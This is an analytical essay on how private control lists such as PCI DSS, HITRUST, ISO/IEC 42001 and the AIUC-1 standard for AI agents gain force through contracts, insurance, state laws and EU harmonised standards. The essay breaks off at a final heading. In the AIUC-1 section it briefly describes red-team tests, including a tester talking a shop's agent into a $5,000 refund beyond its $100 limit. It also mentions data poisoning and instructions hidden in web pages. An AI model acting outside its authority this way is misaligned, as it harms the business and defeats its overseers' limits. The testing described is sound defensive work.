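An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report is voluntary by default, but a customer can require it in a contract, an insurer can refuse cover without it, and a legislature can offer a legal defence to companies that have it. Private lists of security controls have gained force in each of these ways, so cybersecurity offers precedents for AI.

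### Contracts: the payment card rules

PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is the clearest case. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB merged their separate security rules into it in December 2004, and two years later they set up a council to maintain it. Its 12 main requirements cover matters such as encrypting card numbers and restricting who can see them. The council writes the list but punishes nobody. A chain of contracts does that:

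1. A card network requires each bank that handles payments for shops to make those shops comply.
2. The bank puts the same duty into its contract with the shop.
3. If thieves steal card numbers from the shop, the network can charge the bank for fraud losses and replacement cards, and the bank can recover the money from the shop.

In 2014, the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's discovered a theft of card numbers. Mastercard charged the chain's payment processor about $1.9 million, and the processor passed the charge on to the restaurant. Its cyber insurer refused to cover that part of the loss. In 2016, a federal court in Arizona sided with the insurer because the policy excluded liabilities that the restaurant had taken on by contract.

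Since 2010, Nevada law has required businesses in the state that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, a private control list. When the PCI Security Standards Council publishes a new version, the legal duty changes without a vote in the legislature.

Larger merchants face stricter checks. Visa requires a formal assessment from merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year, while most smaller ones fill in a questionnaire about themselves. A contract can make a control list compulsory, but even assessed companies often let their controls lapse. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, reported in 2020 that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined had kept up full compliance between yearly assessments, down from 55.4% four years earlier.

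### Contracts: HITRUST in health care

American health care is a closer precedent for AI because its security requirements started from a broad public law. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, calls for "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards, and the government issues no certificate of compliance. HITRUST, a private organisation founded in 2007, maintains a hub framework that covers HIPAA, NIST's security publications, ISO standards and PCI DSS. It also runs the framework's certification scheme.

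In June 2015, five large health insurers (Anthem, Health Care Services Corporation, Highmark, Humana and UnitedHealth Group) told suppliers that handled their patient data to get HITRUST certification within 24 months. A software company could refuse, but it would lose some of the biggest customers in its market.

The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, does not recognise private certificates and warns that they do not exempt anyone from the law. A supplier needed HITRUST certification to keep its customers but still had to comply with HIPAA separately. Of the three tests for a de facto standard, HITRUST passed the one about buyers, who asked for it by name, but the regulator did not accept it.

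HITRUST introduced an AI security certification in late 2024. Suppliers will have to take it seriously if large customers set a deadline for getting it, as the five insurers did for an earlier HITRUST certification in 2015. The insurers set that deadline because they wanted one certificate to replace the long questionnaires they sent to each supplier. The quality of HITRUST's mapping had little to do with their decision, and a weaker mapping might have served just as well.

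### Contracts: what buyers ask about AI

Some buyers already make demands about AI. Since a revision in 2024, Microsoft's supplier programme has asked suppliers whose AI systems have certain sensitive uses for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A compliance platform may help a supplier prepare, but passing the platform's controls for the standard isn't enough, because a certifier has to issue the certificate.

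Public buyers in Europe can instead use model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. If a city puts these clauses into a contract for software that screens benefit claims, the supplier owes the city roughly what Article 14 requires, and a compliance vendor's control list has no special standing in a dispute.

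Such examples don't show how common these demands are. Dhiman writes that American agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as "an expected baseline", and calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "de facto certifiable expression" of AI governance maturity. Dhiman bases these judgements on an analysis of documents, not a count of contracts. Sellers of certification make similar statements, but they have an obvious interest in doing so.

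Tender notices would provide better evidence than a seller's assurance that "buyers now expect" a certificate. Public buyers in the EU publish their larger contracts in a common database, so a researcher could count how many notices for AI systems mention ISO/IEC 42001 and how many name a private control list. The count should separate notices that require a certificate from those that award extra points for one. For example, if 60 out of 1,000 AI tenders mentioned the standard, 15 of them made it compulsory and one named a vendor's framework, the standard would be a minor condition of doing business and the framework would be close to irrelevant.

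EU procurement law also weakens any single list. A public buyer that asks for a particular quality certificate must accept equivalent certificates from other member states. It must also accept other proof of equivalent measures from a bidder that couldn't get the certificate in time through no fault of its own. A crosswalk can help that bidder show, item by item, that its measures are equivalent. But if the crosswalk marks an important row "intersects with", meaning the two items only partly overlap, a competitor has grounds to object.

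Private buyers are free to be stricter or laxer. Many send questionnaires, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes a standard one to go with its AI Controls Matrix. A questionnaire can spread a private control list even when no contract requires suppliers to adopt it. If a bank's purchasing team copies 200 questions from the matrix, suppliers will organise their evidence around those questions. The answers gain force if the bank attaches them to the contract as promises, because a false answer is then a breach. If the bank only files them, suppliers soon learn that it will accept almost any answer.

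### Insurance: how a question became a requirement

Cyber insurers once had a reputation for asking little of applicants. In a 2017 study, Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues compared the security controls mentioned in 24 application forms from British and American insurers with two well-known control lists. They found that what insurers asked differed from what security specialists regarded as best practice.

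Then ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, raised insurers' costs. The rating agency Fitch calculated that American insurers' losses and defence costs on stand-alone cyber policies reached 73% of premiums in 2020, after averaging 42% over the previous five years. Insurers raised prices and asked much more specific questions. They asked whether an applicant used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) for email, remote access and administrators' accounts. They also asked about offline backups and software that detects intruders. By 2021 many applicants without multi-factor authentication could not get a quote, or got one with much less cover.

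An answer on the form also has legal consequences. Travelers insured International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, after the company stated that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access. Hackers attacked the company in 2022, and Travelers concluded that multi-factor authentication had protected only the firewall. It sued to cancel the policy from the beginning, and the manufacturer soon agreed to the cancellation. A customer who copies a green tick from a compliance platform onto an insurance form may run a similar risk, because the tick may cover only the 480 accounts that the platform can see, while the form asks about every account.

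Insurers have an advantage over most other users of control lists, because their claims records show which controls work. In a 2023 analysis, the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary services, were almost six times less likely to suffer a cyber incident than companies that didn't. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, the control insurers had insisted on most, were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and only when it covered all remote and administrator access. The comparison doesn't prove cause, since companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too. But it gives insurers a reason to revise their lists that vendors who don't pay for breaches lack.

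Insurers can impose a control list only on the companies they cover. The US Government Accountability Office reports that the share of Marsh's clients with cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, so more than half still had no cyber insurer's requirements to meet.

### Insurance: AI exclusions

Many insurers have so far preferred to exclude AI risks rather than require policyholders to control them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI.

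An insurance exclusion gives a control list no force. If a policy excludes every claim that involves AI, a lender with a tested stop button has no more cover than one without, and passing the drill saves it no money. Insurers have a fair reason to be cautious, because they have few AI claims to learn from and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Cyber insurers could rely on the fires and thefts in the rest of their business being unrelated, but a model supplier's mistake can hit a bank, a hospital and a retailer in the same week.

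A small specialist market insures AI. Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model's performance falls far below its original level. Before selling such a policy, an underwriter has to measure the model's performance. If a chatbot gives correct answers 95% of the time at the start and 85% a year later, the insurer can calculate its exposure from that drop, and a mapping to Article 14 adds little to the calculation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the exception because it links insurance to its own private standard.

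The precedent of cyber insurance suggests that insurers may start to require particular AI controls once they have paid enough claims to know what went wrong. Until then, a vendor who promises that its AI controls will lower a client's premium should be able to name an insurer that gives the discount.

### Law: from a voluntary framework to a defence in Ohio

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework took about five years to go from voluntary guidance to a legal defence. President Obama ordered its development in February 2013, and NIST published it a year later for voluntary use, mainly by operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it to manage their own risks, but it remained voluntary for private companies.

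In 2018, Ohio gave private companies an incentive to follow security frameworks on a state list. A business sued in tort over a data breach for allegedly failing to take reasonable security measures has a defence if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes the NIST framework, ISO's information security standards and the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, a private non-profit. PCI DSS counts only together with another listed framework. When the owner of a framework revises it, businesses normally have a year to conform to the new version.

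A private list can thus acquire legal force by being named in a law, as the Center for Internet Security's was. Ohio's law doesn't name any compliance platform's own control list, so a business that relies on one would have to show a court that its controls meet one of the listed frameworks. They need only do so "reasonably", so a few minor gaps needn't defeat the defence. But the business also has to comply with its own written programme, so a policy that was approved on the platform's dashboard but never followed would weaken its case.

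In January 2025, according to Dhiman, the federal government rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted NIST's AI framework, although the framework remained available and widely used. NIST's security framework, by contrast, had gained a stronger order when the presidency changed hands. State laws mattered more to the AI framework's legal standing because it had lost its executive order.

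### Law: Colorado's defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated AI in important decisions about consumers, such as lending and hiring. It required deployers to take "reasonable care". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this through a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. The Act also made following a recognised framework a defence if the attorney general sued.

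The defence had two parts, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk management guidance. A company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The wording joins the two texts with "and", though summaries often describe the defence as open to users of either. A company could instead rely on another recognised framework with standards substantially equivalent to or stricter than the law's requirements, or on one that the attorney general designated.

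Suppose a bank tested its credit model, found that it rejected every applicant with a foreign address, and fixed the fault. That would satisfy the first part. For the second, the bank shows that it passes every control its vendor mapped to the two texts. The attorney general then asks for the bank's procedure for retiring the model, which Govern 1.7 requires. The bank has none, because its vendor had matched Govern 1.7 to a control on monitoring. Passing that control doesn't help, since the bank needed to comply with the NIST framework and hasn't.

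The words "latest version" would also have made a mapping to version 1.0 useless for the defence once NIST published its revision. A vendor that wanted its own list to count as another recognised framework would have had to prove, requirement by requirement, that the list was at least as strict as the law.

Even with the official texts, it could be unclear whether a bank qualified for the defence. There is no certificate for the NIST framework, so two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a bank that left out a quarter of the suggested work had complied. The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not have covered the credit model. A court would have had to settle these questions case by case.

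No court applied the original Colorado law, because the state replaced it before it took effect. Colorado had postponed the law from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences. A company that bought a mapping to prepare for the Colorado defence can no longer use it for that purpose, and the two texts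 it maps to are voluntary.

### Law: the end of one sentence in Texas

Texas still has a provision of this kind in *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026. The law applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. For private companies, it mainly prohibits building or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. It does not impose a general duty to manage AI risk. Greenberg Traurig lists penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a company can cure, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it can't, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

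Lawyers disagree about what the framework provision does. Greenberg Traurig describes it as a standalone safe harbour that protects a company from liability if it substantially complies with the NIST framework or a similar standard. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must have discovered the violation itself, and compliance with a framework counts only if it did so through a risk review.

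The wording favours the second reading. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the provision, which covers defendants who "substantially compl[y]" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework and ends with the words "an internal review process". Those words fit as the last item in a list of ways to discover a violation: feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or, if the company substantially complies with a framework, an internal review process. They would make no sense if framework compliance were a separate defence.

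The difference matters to anyone who buys a mapping for its legal protection. If a journalist finds that a company's chatbot does something the law prohibits, the company could use its framework evidence as a defense under Greenberg Traurig's reading. Under the reading that fits the grammar, the evidence wouldn't help, because the company didn't find the violation itself. The company would have done better to spend some of the money on testing, which is a way to qualify for protection without a framework.

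Under either reading, it would still be unclear whether a vendor's crosswalk qualifies. The Generative AI Profile extends NIST's framework to generative models, with 12 areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, according to Dhiman. An ordinary credit-scoring model isn't generative, so its provider would probably rely on another framework that is "nationally or internationally recognized". The provision doesn't specify who must recognize the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 should qualify easily. A vendor with 5,000 customers could argue that its own list does too, but a careful company wouldn't want to be the first to test that argument in court.

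The word "substantially" means that a company that leaves out some of the 200 suggested actions may still qualify. Its best evidence would be a record of which actions it left out and why each one didn't suit its system, which a dashboard showing 86% doesn't provide.

| State | Operative words | What they offer | Value of a vendor's crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, since 2018 | "Reasonably conforms" to a listed framework | A defence to certain claims after a data breach | Evidence of conformity, if the mapping is accurate |
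| Colorado, repealed in 2026 | "Otherwise in compliance with" the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | A defence for a company that found and cured the violation | Weak evidence, because partial matches leave gaps |
| Texas, since 2026 | "Substantially compl[y]" with a recognised framework | Probably a condition for relying on an internal review | Some evidence, but only if the company found the violation itself |

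### Europe: the presumption of conformity

The EU gives official force to one kind of mapping, the harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requests from the recognised standards bodies to support a law. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it get a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have to disprove conformity, whereas otherwise the provider would have to demonstrate it.

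The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management. Their joint committee has worked on AI since 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the texts, and the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before deciding whether to cite it.

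The first of these standards, EN 18286:2026, is ready. Known in draft as prEN 18286, it sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026 with the sentence "This standard changes everything", but it changed little at that point because the Commission had not yet cited it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October 2026. A provider who followed it in September therefore had a good management system but did not yet benefit from a presumption of conformity.

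A cited standard includes an annex that links the law to the standard's clauses, so the European route contains its own crosswalk. The annex in CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), marks Article 17(2), on adapting the system to the provider's size, as "Not covered". It links the provision on risk management to clause 8.1, but only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. Vendors could learn from both entries, which show the limits of what the standard covers. According to the draft, the presumption lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard.

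The presumption covers only the binding clauses in that table. The draft's recommendations on consulting people whom a system may affect, such as loan applicants, are in a separate guidance annex, so a provider could skip them and keep the presumption.

A private crosswalk, however accurate, gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Neither does the standards committee's own overview of how its standards fit together, which StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes as purely informative. Providers may still use a vendor's controls, because harmonised standards are voluntary. But if an authority later questions the system, the provider has to defend its compliance from the wording of the Act, and the vendor's mapping is not a defence.

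Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of some biometric systems can assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or official common specifications. Otherwise, including when no such standard has been cited yet, they must pay a notified body to do the assessment, even if they have followed a vendor's mapping.

### Where ISO/IEC 42001 falls short of Article 17

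The European Commission does not accept that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate satisfies Article 17, although many companies hoped it would. It says the ISO standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, and it requested a new standard for that reason.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own objectives for AI and manages its work to meet them. The draft European standard instead defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and the management system covers particular AI systems. A lender that met its own objective of faster credit decisions with fewer complaints might satisfy its ISO auditor. Under the European draft, the lender must plan how each credit model will comply with the law, both before the model reaches the market and after every later change.

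The draft also has a table comparing its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. Two cells are empty, one for the strategy for regulatory compliance and one for the whole of clause 9 on operation and control. Combining this table with the one for Article 17 shows which legal duties depend on clauses without an ISO counterpart.

| Duty in Article 17(1) | Clauses in the draft | Counterpart in the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 |
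|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for regulatory compliance, including changes to the system | 4.4, 9.3 | None |
| (e) Technical specifications and standards to apply | 4.4 | None |
| (h) Monitoring the system after sale | 9.4 | None |
| (i) Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | None |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 | For resources only |

Article 17(1) has 13 lettered duties. Four depend entirely on clauses that have no counterpart and a fifth depends on them partly, so at most eight (62%) have a full counterpart. This count is lenient because the comparison pairs whole chapters, such as "Product realization" with "Operation".

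The table understates what the ISO standard covers in one respect, because it compares only the main clauses and omits the Annex A controls, including those on suppliers and on communicating incidents. But the control on incidents concerns informing users, while the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A credit-scoring company could meet the ISO control by emailing every customer about a failure and still break the law by not telling the regulator.

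An ISO certificate remains useful preparation. A company with document control, trained staff and regular management reviews has already built much of what EN 18286 requires. It should add the missing duties and check each one against the final text, which differs from the draft.

### Do late standards leave room for private mappings?

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission did not cite EN 18286 until October 2026. In between, providers who wanted to prepare had the law, general international standards and whatever vendors offered. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it gave standard-writers more time to finish and vendors more time to sell preparation for standards that didn't yet exist.

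The role for private control lists is shrinking under Article 17. A vendor that still presents an ISO/IEC 42001 mapping as the way to meet that article is selling the second-best option, after EN 18286. A separate draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, so a provider that fully follows EN 18286 still gets no presumption of conformity for oversight features such as a stop button. Until the Commission cites a standard on oversight, private lists face less competition from official standards in that area.

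Official standards won't end private mapping, because vendors will map the new standards to their controls as well. That service is reasonable, but the presumption of conformity applies to providers who meet the standard's clauses. A provider doesn't gain it by following a crosswalk that reduces clause 9.5 to "upload an incident policy". A crosswalk is adequate only if its controls include every binding clause in the official annex.

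In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates poor administration in EU institutions, critics of the official process demanded that the committees' minutes and working documents be public and that societal interests have more balanced representation. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even so, outsiders to the official process have a Commission review and an Ombudsman to appeal to, while a customer who dislikes a vendor's mapping of Article 14 can complain only to the vendor.

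### When a private list becomes binding

PCI DSS, HITRUST and the cyber insurers' questions became hard to avoid for similar reasons. In each case, a gatekeeper could withhold something companies needed, such as card payments, contracts with health insurers, or insurance. The gatekeeper required particular controls or a particular certificate, so a general promise to be careful wasn't enough. It also stood to lose money if the controls failed, because card networks and their banks deal with fraud, health insurers answer for their patients' data, and cyber insurers pay claims. Ohio's defence uses a softer version of the same method, with protection from lawsuits as the incentive.

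Even an accurate crosswalk stays optional unless a gatekeeper, such as an insurer, requires it. A large insurer's questionnaire can change what thousands of companies do within a year, even if it is crude.

WebTrust, a seal for online shops, had no gatekeeper to require it, and few shops thought it worth the fee. The American and Canadian accountants' institutes launched it in 1997. An accountant examined a shop's business practices and security, and the shop could then display the seal to reassure customers. The seal had published criteria and the backing of a respected profession, but shoppers didn't refuse to buy from sites without it.

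The same institutes also created a version for certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. That version succeeded, and browser makers such as Microsoft and Mozilla require certificate authorities to pass regular audits against WebTrust or a European equivalent. If an authority fails an audit, the browser can stop trusting its certificates. Visitors to its customers' websites then see a security warning, and the authority's business collapses.

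When an AI credit model wrongly rejects people and nobody can stop it, the applicants suffer most of the harm, but they have no contract with the company that built the model and no say in which controls its customers demand. The bank that buys the model may lose some good borrowers, but it has less reason to insist on a stop drill than a card network has to insist on encryption. Buyers and insurers are therefore more likely to require AI controls that protect themselves, such as those on data leaks and copyright claims, while applicants will depend more on the law for protection.

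## Judging capture: the case of AIUC-1

Most compliance vendors have to wait for an insurer or a large customer to make their controls compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, is trying to supply the insurance itself. It owns AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing code). It also tests agents against the standard, and certifies and insures those that pass. This gives one company a lot of power over the standard, but doesn't by itself show that the standard has been captured. Research in economics, sociology and law on how rules come to serve the people they should restrain suggests what to check.

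### How rules come to serve the regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can give an industry money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A firm with millions at stake will pay people to follow the details, while a customer who stands to lose a few dollars won't.

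Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States had looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway freight travelled too far for trucks to compete much. But states with better roads also had looser limits, as one would expect if legislators just wanted to protect the roads. The results support Stigler's idea but don't rule out the public interest as a motive.

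The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how organisations can help shape the meaning of the laws that govern them without lobbying, which she called *legal endogeneity*. American civil rights law prohibits discrimination at work but does not specify what employers must do to prevent it. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel specialists recommended from one company to the next. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed more than a thousand federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked.

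Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, applied similar concerns to software in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). To automate a legal duty, programmers have to decide what to measure and where to set the threshold. These are legal judgements, but the user sees only the result and tends to trust it. Managers and regulators can rarely inspect the choices behind it. Bamberger pointed to banks that, before the financial crisis, relied on risk software whose assumptions few of their managers understood.

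The closest work to the subject of AI crosswalks is Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Outsourcing Privacy* (2021), which examine vendors of privacy compliance tools. A company that buys such a tool also gets the vendor's reading of the law. Vendors favour the duties that software handles well, such as keeping records, over harder ones such as designing a product to collect less data.

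Five questions follow from these accounts:

1. Who writes the standard? Waldman's vendors interpreted the law through the products they sold.
2. Who pays? Stigler's theory predicts that rules will favour whoever has the most money at stake.
3. Who may change it? The owner of a standard can loosen it later, after buyers have come to trust the name.
4. Who can see the tests? Bamberger's concern was with judgements that nobody outside the software company can inspect.
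5. Who can object? Edelman's employees had grievance procedures, but judges seldom asked whether the procedures helped them.

### What AIUC-1 contains

AIUC set out the version of 15 July 2026 in a supplement to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. It has 51 requirements in force:

| Subject | Requirements | Example |
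|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent catastrophic misuse |

Under these requirements, AIUC lists about 120 measures that a company "should" take and about 65 that it "may" take.

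AIUC-1 is more than a crosswalk because it includes technical tests of the agent itself. In its submission, AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Requirement D003 requires settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on its transactions, and a log of every tool it uses. Under D004, a tester then tries to make the agent act outside its authority. If a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 and the tester talks it into refunding $5,000, the agent fails, however good the shop's written refund policy is.

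This is an advantage over most of the controls compliance platforms offer. Sensiba, one of AIUC-1's auditors, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI but doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba earns fees from AIUC-1 audits, but the argument is correct.

Technical testing doesn't cover every part of the standard. For F002, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the only measure a company "should" take is to provide test results from the developer of the underlying model. It "may" also monitor for such misuse. This is reasonable for a firm that builds a sales agent on somebody else's model, since it can't test the model's knowledge of weapons. But a buyer who sees "societal risk" on the certificate may be relying entirely on the model developer's word for this part.

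### One requirement and its official source

Requirement B001 shows how AIUC uses an official text. It calls for adversarial testing "in line with adversarial threat taxonomy", and the guidance suggests NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (edition AI 100-2e2023). NIST's document defines types of attack, such as poisoning a model's training data or hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read, and describes possible defences, but it doesn't require testing.

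AIUC added nearly everything that makes B001 demanding. A company has to arrange testing at least quarterly, keep secure records, and give each weakness an owner and a deadline. So here the private standard requires more than its official source rather than diluting it.

The reference is out of date, however. NIST published a new edition in March 2025 with more material on autonomous agents, the subject of AIUC-1. AIUC lists the new edition among the sources of its submission, but the guidance for B001 still cites the old one. This probably does little practical harm, because the guidance cites NIST's taxonomy only as an example and AIUC can update its own attacks at any time. Still, the outdated citation shows that a standard can contain old references even when it is updated quarterly.

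### An optional stop button

But AIUC-1 is weaker than the law on human oversight. The requirement closest to Article 14's stop button is C009, which calls for ways to "pause, stop, or redirect" the system. C007 calls for an alert when an output is risky enough to need human review. AIUC describes both as optional, so an agent can earn the certificate without either.

C009 also gives the controls to "users", while Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. Being able to end a chat with a bank's agent does little for a loan applicant if the agent has already rejected the application. The bank's overseer needs to be able to stop the agent for everyone, and to know when to do so. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* makes a similar point about the Act, that technical features such as alerts must be matched with people ready to act on them. In a set-theory mapping, C009 and the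 stop-button clause intersect.

AIUC gave financial regulators stricter advice. It proposed in its submission that staff be able to pause an agent or move it to a safe state, and that somebody test "the effectiveness of that intervention". No measure under C009 includes such a test. AIUC-1's requirements on planning for failures give "system freeze capabilities" as an example, so some certified companies will have a working stop mechanism, but a company can list one in its plan without anyone having tried it.

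This gap has an innocent explanation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that standards and thresholds suit documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, but that traditional methods can't easily test whether human oversight is effective. An agent also has many possible customers, some of whom may not want a person involved in every decision. Still, a stop drill would be much easier to run than thousands of simulated attacks.

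AIUC's supporters sometimes overlook this. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a member of AIUC's consortium, says the standard "operationalizes and extends" the EU AI Act, and cites the published crosswalks that link every requirement to existing standards. That description is fair for adversarial testing, but a company that relies on the certificate could skip human oversight measures that the Act will require of high-risk systems from December 2027.

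### Who writes the standard and who may change it

AIUC writes the standard with advice from a consortium of security chiefs. The consortium had more than 60 members when Schellman became the first authorised auditor, and more than 250 when KPMG announced it would join. Most members presumably work for companies that buy agents, so they have good reason to want strict tests. This makes AIUC-1 harder for sellers to capture than a standard they wrote themselves.

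But security chiefs are accountable for data leaks and break-ins, and representing loan applicants isn't part of their job. The consortium's make-up may help explain why AIUC-1 has ten security requirements while its human oversight requirements are optional, although AIUC has not given this as the reason.

KPMG shows how one firm can hold several roles. It had its own agent certified and now helps shape the standard used to certify others. In KPMG's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If this means that KPMG will carry out AIUC-1 audits, it will be a client, an adviser and an auditor of the same scheme. None of these roles is improper alone, but together they give KPMG a reason not to criticise AIUC in public.

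AIUC decides on changes to the standard and makes them every quarter. A public log lists them, including the merger of two requirements into others early in 2026. Quarterly revision suits a field in which new attacks appear every month, whereas ISO committees usually take years to revise a standard. But certificates from different quarters may rest on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know the version number. AIUC's submission recommends that assurance records include one.

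*AIUC-1*, by the software documentation project arc42, calls the standard an "attempt" and notes that a single small company drives it. If AIUC ran out of money or were sold to a company that makes agents, the new owner could rewrite the standard within one quarter. AIUC is less fragile than it was because it has raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

### Who pays, and who helps the client pass

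The company that wants the certificate pays for the audit and chooses its auditor. Security executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that this can affect how closely the auditor looks at the evidence, as it has with SOC 2. Auditors compete for repeat business, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that BSI, a large international certifier, now offers the operational part of the audit alongside Schellman.

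Clients also have a say over what gets tested. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which of its products count and which one to certify. AIUC has proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board for the glossary of the board's report, and could easily improve AIUC-1 by adding it there too. Until it does, a software company with a cautious agent for answering questions and a riskier one for moving money can certify the first and put the badge on its home page.

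AIUC's role is more unusual. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an explanation written for Schellman, describes how AIUC's team finds a client's gaps and helps fix them before the audit, while Schellman acts only as an independent assessor. This help makes agents safer if the client really repairs them, but AIUC then tests the agent it helped repair and decides whether to issue the certificate. The rules for ISO certifiers prohibit them from offering management-system consultancy to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

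The cost of certification may also keep competitors out, as Stigler would expect. Six requirements call for outside testing every quarter. A large software company can easily pay for this, but a start-up with a safer agent could lose a contract because it can't afford a certificate. This becomes a serious problem only if many buyers insist on AIUC-1.

### Who can see the tests and who can object

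Anyone can read AIUC-1's requirements, the list of acceptable evidence and the history of changes. In this respect AIUC is more open than ISO, which charges for its standards. OWASP, an outside non-profit community that publishes lists of software risks, has used this access to produce a crosswalk to AIUC-1 and pick out eight priority areas.

AIUC carries out the technical tests itself. Accredited auditors assess the controls, but nobody outside AIUC is responsible for repeating the attacks used in the tests. Requirements such as C010 call for "expert third parties" and records of their independence. AIUC is a third party to the client, but it also owns the standard and earns money from the result.

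AIUC has a good reason to keep the attacks secret. If it published them, developers could train their agents to withstand those particular attacks and stay vulnerable to similar ones. But a university laboratory under a confidentiality agreement could rerun a sample of the tests without making the attacks public, and check whether it counts the same outputs as failures.

Buyers do get a substantial document. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the summary of a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, mentions a 100-page audit report and claims that it replaces about 70% of the questions that buyers and vendors exchange. The 70% figure is a sales claim, but a buyer should still learn more from the report than from a one- or two-page ISO certificate.

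People with complaints have fewer options. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, as Zeltser notes, so no accreditation body can overrule it as ANAB or UKAS can overrule an ISO certifier. A consortium member can ask for a stricter requirement, and a buyer can refuse the certificate. An applicant whom a certified agent wrongly rejected can do neither, and may never learn that the agent was certified.

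### How AIUC-1 spread

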